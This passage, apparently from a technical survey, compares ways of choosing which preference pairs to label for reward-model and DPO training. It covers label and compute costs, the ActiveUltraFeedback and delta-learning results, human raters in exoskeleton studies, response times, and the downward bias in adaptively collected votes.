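Oh and colleagues found that, on an Nvidia H200 chip, one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long. They conclude that the extra computing time makes marginal gains hard to justify, but whether that is right depends on who supplies the labels.

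Suppose that random selection needs 10,000 labels, active selection needs 9,000, a label costs $1 and an hour on the chip costs $3. If each cycle handles a batch of 64 labels, active selection takes 141 cycles and adds 6.7 hours of computing, so it saves $1,000 in labels and adds about $20 in computing costs. If a language model supplied the labels at a tenth of a cent each, active selection would save only $1 in labels for the same computing cost.

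The saving needed to break even follows from the added cost per label, c, and the price per label, p. If active selection saves a share s of the labels, it pays when

s > c / (p + c).

In this example, c is about 0.22 cents. To lower the total cost, active selection must therefore save more than 0.2% of the labels if they cost $1 each, 2.2% if they cost ten cents, and 69% if they cost a tenth of a cent. For human labels, a twentyfold increase in computing time is a minor expense. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, however, the large-margin rule often did worse than random selection with the same number of labels, so changing the price per label would not make up for the difference.

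Delay can cost far more than computing. If 20 raters earning $15 an hour were paid to wait while the system chose each batch, 6.7 hours of waiting would cost about $2,000, twice what the method saves on labels. Active selection would then have to save more than 18% of the labels to break even. A developer can avoid the wait by preparing the next batch while raters work on the current one, but must then choose the pairs with a model that hasn't learned from the latest answers.

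## Which pair of responses is most useful to label?

A pair that helps a developer find the best response can still be a poor training example. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, which tested how well a reward model could pick out good responses. When a team at ETH Zurich later used a similar rule to build a training set for DPO, the resulting model improved only half as much as one trained on random pairs.

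*ActiveUltraFeedback*, an ETH Zurich project presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared nine ways of choosing pairs. The researchers used each resulting set of labels to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model with DPO.

### Thirty responses to every prompt

The pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time, in five steps:

1. Thirty openly available language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
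2. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model scores the responses. The estimate for each response is the heads' average score, and the spread is their standard deviation.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses to each prompt, using upper and lower bounds that lie one or two spreads from the estimate.
4. A large language model, Qwen3 235B, judges which of the two is better.
5. The researchers update the heads on the labels so far and move on to the next 64 prompts.

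The judge marks each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and the response with the higher average wins. Each mark is the average of the five possible digits, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one, so a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 makes 4.6. With whole digits, 14.7% of pairs tied, and the weighted marks eliminated these ties. Letting the judge reason first made it agree less often with existing labels, because it usually became certain of a single digit. The judge agreed with people's preferences 62.7% of the time.

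### What each rule selects

Suppose four responses to a prompt have the following scores, with bounds one spread wide.

| Response | Estimated score | Spread | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The optimistic chance that one response beats another is σ(its upper bound − the other's lower bound). The pessimistic chance is σ(its lower bound − the other's upper bound). Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits:

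- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range between the pessimistic and optimistic chances. For B against C, the range runs from σ(1.5 − 1.5) = 50% to σ(2.1 + 0.5) = 93%. No other pair has such a wide range, so InfoMax selects B and C. For A against D, it runs only from 92% to 97%.
- Double Thompson sampling again pairs the winners of two random draws, but here it draws each response's value uniformly between its bounds. A has the highest value 81% of the time and B has it otherwise, so the pair is A and B unless the rule runs out of redraws and picks a random opponent.
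- MaxMinLCB finds each response's pessimistic chance against its toughest opponent and takes the response for which this is highest. It then pairs that response with its toughest opponent. A's worst case is 43%, against B, while the worst cases for B, C and D are 33%, 6% and 3%. The pair is again A and B.

The ETH Zurich team added two rules that look for a large difference in quality:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the response with the highest value in one set of draws and the response with the lowest value in another. D always has the lowest value here, so the pair is A and D 81% of the time and B and D otherwise.
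- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a win. This is A over D, at σ(2.2 + 1.3) = 97%.

This InfoMax is cruder than Google DeepMind's infomax rule because it combines bounds on separate scores instead of measuring how much the heads' predicted preferences vary. Its results may therefore understate how well Google DeepMind's version can perform.

### One set of labels, two tests

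The researchers ran every rule on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained two copies of Tülu 3, an instruction-following model with eight billion parameters, on each resulting set of pairs. One copy became a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. They trained the other with DPO and averaged its scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the middle columns give the judge's average marks for the responses in each pair.

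| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

As intended, Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB typically chose two excellent responses. That would suit a developer who wanted the best answer to each prompt or was showing the responses to live users. But the two responses differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 marks, and DPO learned little from them.

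InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and so hard to predict. Its pairs were just as poor for DPO, but they produced a reward model at least as good as the one from random pairs. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 in the reward-model column as noise, and InfoMax's score is within that margin of both random selection and DRTS.

The evidence that the two new rules beat random selection is much stronger for DPO than for reward modelling. When the team repeated each rule with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the gain from the single run of random selection in the table. The team tuned the rules separately for each purpose, and the repeats may have used the settings tuned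 for DPO. Single runs on four collections of prompts are more favourable to the new rules, with average reward-model gains of 0.31 for DRTS, 0.32 for DeltaUCB and 0.28 for random selection.

With the two new rules, DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the bandit rules. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward modelling, which needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

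The DPO saving depends partly on labels that others had already collected. The heads used features from a Skywork reward model trained on a very large collection of preferences, which could probably distinguish many good responses from bad ones from the start. A developer in a specialised field might have no such model.

Generating 30 responses to each of the 60,000 prompts took about 600 hours on Nvidia chips. At $3 an hour, that is 3 cents a prompt, which is much less than a $1 human label but 30 times the price of a 0.1-cent label from a language model.

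### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

The ETH Zurich team based its new rules on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs improve a model even though the preferred response is no better than what the model can already write. Training the model to prefer that response to a worse one makes it better than either response, even though training it to imitate the preferred response would not help and might do harm.

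Geng and colleagues showed this effect in a deliberately simple experiment that defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average, and training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO had trained the model to write more or fewer headings, depending on which response was preferred, rather than to match the number in the preferred response. The same tendency could be harmful if the preferred responses were consistently longer or more flattering.

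The method also worked on ordinary tasks. Geng and colleagues trained the same Tülu model to prefer responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. Without using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's response was better. Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5. Tülu's original preference data, made with much stronger models and about $10,000 of judgements by GPT-4o, had raised the average to 63.0.

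GPT-4o agreed with the assumption about size on 80.5% of the pairs. Replacing the assumed labels with GPT-4o's own gave an average of 62.9, so changing about a fifth of the labels brought no overall improvement.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose a student model is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines of their angles with the true direction are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so the push along the true direction is proportional to 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. This is positive even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

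The teachers' errors also shift the student, but in a space with many dimensions they are usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so they do little damage if training stops in time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve this student.

### A baseline that needs no labels

*ActiveUltraFeedback* included a version of this method called DeltaQwen, which always counts the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the highest DPO gain of all nine methods, 0.137. Most of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2, the test of general helpfulness. On the other three benchmarks, its average gain was 0.077, compared with 0.083 for DRTS.

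The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs gained only 0.100, the lowest of the nine. The ETH Zurich team attributes this to the narrow range of responses. A reward model can probably fit such data by learning to recognise the larger Qwen model's style, which would help little when comparing responses from other models.

For DPO training, DRTS needs far fewer labels than random selection, but given this baseline, a developer working on everyday tasks may not need any. Paying for labels makes more sense if the developer also wants a reward model, or if a larger model's answers are not reliably better, as may be true in expert fields.

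### Why a large gap is not always enough

A large average gap doesn't guarantee a large gain. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and found that results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 marks out of 5, then levelled off. The random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* produced only about a third of DRTS's gain, even though their average gap of 0.96 was above that level. The two projects used different judges and benchmarks, so their scales may not match. The kind of difference may matter too, because two fixed models probably differ fairly consistently, while random pairs from 30 models differ in many ways.

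The quality of both responses also matters. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training Tülu on these pairs with DPO made it worse and lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. The researchers suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour. Double Thompson sampling in *ActiveUltraFeedback* often selected two strong responses from large models, so it may have had the same problem.

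The ETH Zurich team's test of different response pools supports this explanation. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, which is about what the bandit rules gained. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with a mixture of the five largest and five smallest. DRTS therefore needs some weak models in the pool, but a developer could use the ten-model mixture to generate a third as many responses and keep most of the gain.

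Responses drawn from one model may not differ enough from one another. Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs with large implicit-reward margins among a model's own responses. Those margins also measure how far the model's preferences have moved during training, which is an unreliable guide to response quality.

The training algorithm also mattered. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that adjusts for response length, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also beat DRTS with DPO, so a developer who already had 60,000 random labels would have gained more by switching to SimPO than by collecting new pairs. DRTS still reached its best results with many fewer labels.

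The unsuitable pairs could do serious damage with IPO, another relative of DPO. When the team used it to train on InfoMax's pairs, the model's score on grade-school math fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

### Labelling one pair and training on another

Zhao and Jun recommend asking raters about near-ties because those pairs are the most ambiguous. This advice seems to conflict with the results for DRTS because the goals differ. Zhao and Jun wanted to learn which response raters prefer, while training on a DPO example has to improve the language model.

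Of the four responses, A scores 0.2 above B and 3.0 above D, so the model gives A a 55% chance of beating B and a 95% chance of beating D. At the start of DPO, every label pushes towards its winner with the same weight, ½. If raters follow these probabilities, the average push towards A is 0.55 × ½ − 0.45 × ½ = 0.05 when the opponent is B and 0.45, nine times as strong, when it is D.

However, the developer could have predicted the label for A and D with 95% confidence before paying for it. The pair is valuable for training, but the rater's answer adds little information. For B and C, the answer would help establish whether C is nearly as good as B or much worse.

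Close pairs did badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback* even though their labels were consistent. The judge's scores were fixed, so it always preferred the same response in a pair, and every near-tie pushed DPO at full strength towards a response that was barely better.

A developer can avoid this conflict by collecting labels that improve a reward model, then using that model to build the training pairs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) partly do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's second tenfold saving. They send the most uncertain pair to the simulated rater, but also train the language model on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. In the example, the rater would compare B with C, and the language model would also learn to prefer A to D.

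Asghari and colleagues' online variant, which built its extra training pairs the same way but sent random pairs to the rater, had a lower win rate. They report that the larger scoring head in the information-directed variant did not improve their other methods, so the choice of pairs to send to the rater probably accounts for most of the difference.

Separating the two uses explains why InfoMax's pairs were bad for DPO but adequate for a reward model, and why a similar rule worked well for Google DeepMind. It doesn't fully explain the results for double Thompson sampling, whose labels produced the best reward model in 2024 but a worse one than random selection did in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. This may be because the tests differed. The 2024 test was to pick the best of 100 responses from one language model, so accuracy about the strongest responses mattered most. RewardBench 2 tests a wider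 range of abilities, including recognising factual errors and unsafe answers, and training almost entirely on pairs of excellent responses gives a reward model few examples of either.

DPO does not always require separate training pairs, either. Liu and colleagues' agent, SEA, trained mainly on the pairs it sent to the rater and still beat random selection. The model being trained generated the responses, so they were unlikely to be far beyond its ability.

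The benefit of pairing responses that differ widely in quality probably depends on how hard it is to find a good response and a bad one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tested MaxMin, which has the judge mark all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. This took 15 times as many marks as DRTS but gave a slightly smaller DPO gain, 0.111. When the models differ so much in ability, a rough estimate of quality is enough, and a better reward model would add little. Labels that make the reward model more accurate should be worth more when all the responses come from one model, because the differences are subtler and model size can't be used to predict which response is better.

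The ETH Zurich team could test this with its existing pipeline by collecting 10,000 labels with InfoMax, using the resulting reward model to pick the best and worst responses to each prompt, and training on those pairs with DPO. It could then compare the result with a model trained on 10,000 labels collected with DRTS. Running the comparison first with responses from all 30 models and then with responses from Tülu alone would show when it helps to label one pair and train on another.

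## What changes when the raters are real people?

Almost all the language-model experiments described so far used simulated raters or answers people had given long before. Robotics researchers have more often used adaptive algorithms to question people directly, because a household robot or a walking aid has to suit one particular user. That user may answer a few dozen questions but not thousands, so a wasted question matters more.

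### Two options that look the same

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing a robot's questions by volume removal. They used a linear reward model, with features such as a movement's speed and its distance from obstacles. The algorithm keeps a large sample of plausible weights for these features. Each answer makes some of the weights less likely, so it picks the question whose answer should eliminate the largest share.

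If the sampled weights give option A an average chance p̄ of winning, an answer of A removes 1 − p̄ of the volume and an answer of B removes p̄. The expected removal is

p̄ × (1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄) × p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄),

which reaches its maximum of one half when p̄ is 50%. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robot learning, credits Sadigh and colleagues with showing that this objective has diminishing returns, which gives some theoretical support for choosing one question at a time.

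However, two identical movements also make p̄ exactly 50%, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that such a pair always achieves the maximum. The person can only answer at random, and every set of weights gives either answer a 50% chance. The answer therefore halves the probability of every set, which counts as removing half the volume under the formula, but the algorithm learns nothing because the sets' relative plausibility is unchanged.

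Volume removal had still worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search usually stopped at a more useful question before it found a pair of identical options.

### Questions that people can answer

Their own rule chooses the question with the most mutual information, which is how much the answer should reveal about the weights:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known.

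Uncertainty is measured in bits. An answer that is equally likely to go either way has one bit, one that is 95% likely to go a particular way has 0.29, and a certain answer has none. The first term is high when the algorithm can't predict the answer, and the second is high when the person would struggle to choose.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, where every ideal speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Suppose a speed's score falls by 1 for each metre per second it differs from the ideal, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

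| Speeds compared | Expected volume removed | Uncertainty about the answer | Person's own uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. But a rater whose ideal speed is 2 metres per second would choose 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, and 2.5 over 7.5 more than 99% of the time. Mutual information excludes the uncertainty caused by the rater's noise, as the disagreement rule for ensembles does.

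Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing questions, mutual information and volume removal. They recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They found the mutual-information questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour learned from the mutual-information questions.

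The study shows that mutual information is better than volume removal, but it didn't test random questions. In simulations, mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. To encourage consistent answers, participants ranked the features before they started, so their choices may have been less noisy than those of ordinary raters.

### Comparing ways of walking

Atalante, a motorized exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, moves the legs of people who can't walk unaided. Its designers have no formula for comfort, and they can't judge it by energy use because the machine does the work.

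Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked three able-bodied people to compare 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Their algorithm, CoSpar, uses Thompson sampling to select a gait for each trial. The participant tries it, says whether it was better than the previous one, and can ask for a longer or shorter step. The researchers limited comparisons to the preceding trial because people had difficulty remembering more than two trials.

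After 20 trials each, the walkers tried three step lengths that the model had given its highest, middle and lowest scores. They ranked the three without knowing the model's predictions. All three walkers' rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger trial that adjusted six gait features at once, including step width and pelvis tilt. Ten settings for each feature would give a million gaits, too many for CoSpar to score. The new version, LineCoSpar, therefore scores only the gaits on a random line through the current favourite, plus those the walker has already tried or suggested.

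Six able-bodied people completed 30 trials each. The researchers then had each person compare the predicted favourite with four random gaits, without telling them that the learning had ended. Four people preferred the favourite every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once, which makes 20 out of 24 comparisons, or 83%. Comparison with random gaits is a weak test, though, because a gait better than five-sixths of the alternatives would do about as well, even if it was far from the best.

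People's favourite gaits differed greatly. One person's had steps of 8.4 centimetres and another's had steps of 17.7 centimetres, near opposite ends of the available range. Averaging their preferences might produce a gait that suited neither.

Both trials show that an adaptive algorithm can learn something useful from a few dozen human answers. They don't show how many answers adaptive selection saved, because no walker tested a random sequence of gaits for comparison. These labels are also slow to collect. In the second trial, 36 walks took about an hour, after an hour of setup.

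Designers learn little about other gaits from finding one good one. *ROIAL* (2020) instead estimated each user's preferences across a range of gaits, and asked only about those meant to be safe and comfortable. Its trial, again with three people, varied four gait features. A developer collecting preference data may face a similar constraint if some responses would disturb the raters.

### What simulated raters leave out

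A simulated rater usually prefers the option that scores higher under some formula, apart from random noise, but people may use a different standard. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot performing a task. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower true reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a guide for close calls.

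Active selection can make such differences more harmful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) describes how a model judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary mix of comparisons but not over the comparisons that a rule selects. For example, a judge might overrate detailed recipes and underrate detailed tax advice. With equal numbers of each, the average weight on detail could be about right, but a rule that selected mostly tax comparisons would push it too low.

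People also want to be able to call two options a tie. The walkers in Tucker and colleagues' study could answer "no preference", but the algorithms did not use that answer. Bıyık and colleagues treat "about equal" as evidence that the two scores are close. Forcing a choice discards this evidence and gives the algorithm a random label. Under their setting for the smallest difference a person can notice, options with equal scores receive the "about equal" answer 46% of the time, compared with 10% for options whose scores differ by 3. In simulations, allowing this answer consistently reduced the number of wrong choices.

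Fatigue is harder to model because it can coincide with difficulty. An algorithm that presents pairs with large differences first and small ones later gives a person the hardest questions at the end of a session. If the answers then become inconsistent, the algorithm can't distinguish fatigue from closeness between the options. Random order at least spreads the effects of fatigue over all kinds of pairs. Neither Tucker and colleagues' reports nor Bıyık and colleagues' study gives a measure of fatigue.

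Preferences can also change, and Tucker and colleagues suggest that future algorithms should account for changes that occur as users get used to the exoskeleton. Most methods treat old and new labels as equally relevant. Zhou and Biyik's Kalman filter adds a little uncertainty to every weight before each update, which gives recent answers slightly more influence. Over 60 questions, this adds 0.006 to a starting variance of 0.07, so the filter could follow only slow changes. Much larger additions stopped it from learning at all.

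An exoskeleton user answers one question at a time, so the algorithm can update after each answer. A labelling project has many raters working at once. If 50 people each take a minute per comparison and refitting the model takes three minutes, about 150 answers arrive before the new model is ready, so the algorithm must choose questions in batches. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) presents a method that fills each batch with questions that are informative and differ from one another. Its tests on preference questions used simulated reward functions, although the paper suggests tuning the method in simulation before using it with people.

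### Hard questions take longer

Simulated raters that follow the Bradley–Terry model give noisier answers to close pairs but answer every pair equally quickly, whereas people take longer on close pairs. Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in score is larger. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry, and the average decision time for a score gap s is proportional to tanh(s/2) / (s/2).

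| Score gap | Chance that the better option wins | Decision time, relative to an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

A pair that splits evenly therefore takes about twice as long to decide as one that splits 98 to 2. This excludes the time spent reading the options. For long responses, reading is probably much of the total time, so the percentage difference would be smaller.

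In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated algorithms that had a fixed amount of the participant's time to find the best option. A design that left out the p(1 − p) factor, which gives more weight to close pairs, made fewer errors on all three datasets than one that included it. Including the factor had helped in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where every label used the same share of the budget.

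Close pairs take longer to judge, and they are hard to identify before the algorithm has learned the person's preferences. Li and colleagues tested a design that favoured close pairs and ignored response time. When they supplied it with the true weights, it beat the other design for preferences of moderate strength.

A reduction in labels can overstate the reduction in rater time, because the selected pairs may take longer to judge. For example, a rule that halves the number of labels needed but selects pairs that take 60% longer would reduce total rater time by only 20%.

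| Selection | Labels | Seconds per label | Rater time | Cost at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 60 | 167 hours | $2,000 |
| Active | 5,000 | 96 | 133 hours | $1,600 |

Active selection takes 20% less time, since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. If the answers were also noisier than the simulation assumed, and the developer needed 25% more of them to compensate, active selection would also take 167 hours and save no time.

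A developer who pays by the label does not see the extra time that harder pairs take. At 20 cents a label, the bill would fall by half, to $1,000, but the raters' earnings would drop from $12 to $7.50 an hour. That would give them a reason to hurry through the pairs that need the most thought.

### Response time as a measure of strength

The time raters take to choose may itself be useful data. A preference label doesn't record how strong the preference was, and asking raters to state its strength takes more effort. Li and colleagues estimate strength from how quickly people choose. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. If 20 people all choose A in two comparisons, taking one second on average in the first and four in the second, the labels are identical but the estimated strengths are 1 and 0.25.

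Adding response times reduced errors on all three datasets. But the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, and Li and colleagues warn that crowd workers' times may be unreliable because their attention varies.

Response times could also help when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer response A by 2 points and 40% prefer response B by 6, A wins about 53% of comparisons, although B's average score is 1.2 points higher. A reward model fitted to the labels would favour A. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater answers only once. Their main result assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a hasty rater would appear to have strong preferences. They tested the method on artificial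 data and on choices between rewards available at different times, and note that standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

The evidence from language data is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each worker's own answers from quickest to slowest, which avoids comparing fast workers with slow ones, and trains the reward model to predict larger score gaps for the quicker answers. With simulated response times, this method matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data. It performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowd workers.

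The MultiPref workers also had to rate how strong their preferences were, judge several qualities separately and justify their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this extra work obscured the link between time and strength. Agreement between workers was a better signal, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by three percentage points. However, measuring agreement took four people per pair, which makes it a poor fit when the goal is to collect fewer labels. Workers' own strength ratings added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

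### Live raters and language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on comparisons that an algorithm selected and live raters then labelled. The caption contest has adaptive selection and thousands of live raters, but its purpose is to find funny captions. In the Skywork project, people labelled some pairs but language models labelled most, and the project did not include a comparison with random selection.

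Cost is one reason to test these methods with simulated raters. Lin and colleagues explain that they used a reward model as the rater because their language model writes new responses in every round, and they would have had to pay people to compare them each time. Zhao and Jun used human answers from an existing dataset. Their experiment tests whether a rule can find informative labels among those already collected, but not whether people would take longer to answer the selected questions or how they would answer a whole session of them.

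Good results with simulated raters may not carry over to a group of people with different preferences. None of Zhou and Biyik's five methods predicted crowd workers' choices well, because the workers' preferences varied too much. Such variation is less of a problem for an exoskeleton, which has to suit only one person, than for a chatbot's reward model, which usually combines the preferences of many.

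*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested selected comparisons with live raters, aiming to identify the better of two language models from as few human judgements as possible. A prompt is little use if both models answer it equally well. Raters can easily choose between the answers to a prompt that asked for a sentence using "kitchen", "sit" and "table", because one model wrote about a man sitting at a table and the other wrote "The kitchen sits at the table."

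Boubdir and colleagues used the probabilities that each model gave to the words in its own response to predict which prompts would produce clear choices. They calculated how much the two sequences of probabilities differed and put the prompts with the largest differences first. The calculation needs no labels, so the order is ready before rating begins and raters don't have to wait for updates. Up to ten people judged each pair of models, and they agreed about 70% of the time.

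Among the top fifth of prompts, this order produced up to 54% fewer ties than random order. The number of labels needed falls by a smaller percentage. If 30% of random comparisons ended in ties, a developer would need 143 comparisons to get 100 clear choices. Cutting ties by 54% would reduce this to 116, which is 19% fewer.

It is unclear whether the same order would help train a reward model. Comparisons that raters find easy may be ones the reward model already predicts correctly. The formula compares only how confident the models were and ignores what they wrote, so it doesn't measure what a reward model has yet to learn.

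## Can votes collected adaptively still be trusted?

An adaptive algorithm uses early votes to decide which options to show again. An option that gets poor early votes may rarely be shown again, so its recorded average tends to stay too low even if every rater answers honestly. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens with many common bandit algorithms.

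### How early bad luck stays in the record

Suppose people rate captions 1 for "funny" and 0 for "unfunny". Captions A and B are each funny to half the audience, so each has a true average of 0.5. The organisers collect one rating for each caption, then a third for the caption that scored higher, or for A if the two tie. The table gives each caption's expected average after the third rating.

| First ratings (A, B) | Third rating goes to | Average of A | Average of B |
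|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 |
| All four cases | | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both captions average 0.44 instead of 0.50. If A's first rating is a 1, A always gets a second rating, which tends to pull its average down towards 0.5. If A's first rating is a 0, A gets a second rating only when B's first rating is also a 0, and otherwise A's average stays at 0.

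The proof covers any rule that meets two conditions. First, raising an option's average rating, with everything else unchanged, must never make the rule stop choosing that option. Second, when the rule does not choose an option, that option's ratings must not affect which of the others it chooses. Always picking the current leader meets both conditions, and so do lil'UCB and Thompson sampling. With these rules, the expected average rating of every option, including the best, is at or below its true value.

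The bias can be large in short runs. Nie and colleagues simulated lil'UCB on two options with true averages of 1.0 and 0.75, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1. After eight ratings the bias was −0.26, about as large as the difference between the options. In longer runs the best option's average recovered because lil'UCB kept sampling it, but the averages of worse options could stay too low.

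Reporting only the winner's average causes the opposite error, an overestimate. In the caption example, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.69, although neither caption's true average is above 0.5. This happens even though each caption's own average is biased downward.

Neither error invalidates the guarantees of best-arm identification, because anytime bounds hold however many ratings an option receives. The errors matter when somebody uses the averages for another purpose, such as ranking the losing options or training a reward model. For this reason, *The New Yorker*'s caption ratings, which researchers have used to train language models, probably underrate the weaker captions slightly.

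One way to remove the bias is to collect two ratings at each step, using one to guide the algorithm and only the other to estimate the averages. This leaves half the data out of the estimates, and in short simulated runs, Nie and colleagues found that it raised the squared error by 1–35% compared with the biased averages. Their own method estimates the true averages by finding the values that best explain both the ratings and the algorithm's choices. It removed 82–98% of the bias and reduced the squared error by 1–60%. However, the developer must know the selection rule exactly and add random noise to its choices while collecting the data.

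### Choosing which chatbots to compare

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models between April 2023 and January 2024.

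Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so the platform has to decide which pairs to show. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote should shrink its confidence interval:

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)).

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is the estimated variance of a vote. In the paper, v is the variance after weighting, which the next part explains. The example below uses the variance of an unweighted vote, p(1 − p), where p is the first model's win rate.

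| Pair | Win rate | Votes so far | Error now | Error after one more vote | Reduction | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 100 | 0.0500 | 0.0498 | 0.0002 | 7% |
| A and C | 50% | 25 | 0.1000 | 0.0981 | 0.0019 | 58% |
| B and D | 90% | 25 | 0.0600 | 0.0588 | 0.0012 | 35% |

If the rule draws A and C, that pair will have 26 votes, and its chance of selection in the next round will fall to 56%. The number of votes matters more than the closeness of the match. Quadrupling the votes on a pair divides the expected reduction by about eight, while moving from a 90% win rate to an even match raises it by only two thirds.

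### Weighting votes by their probability

The rule draws pairs at random instead of always taking the one with the largest reduction, so each vote had a known probability of being collected. The analyst can correct for unequal sampling by dividing each vote by that probability.

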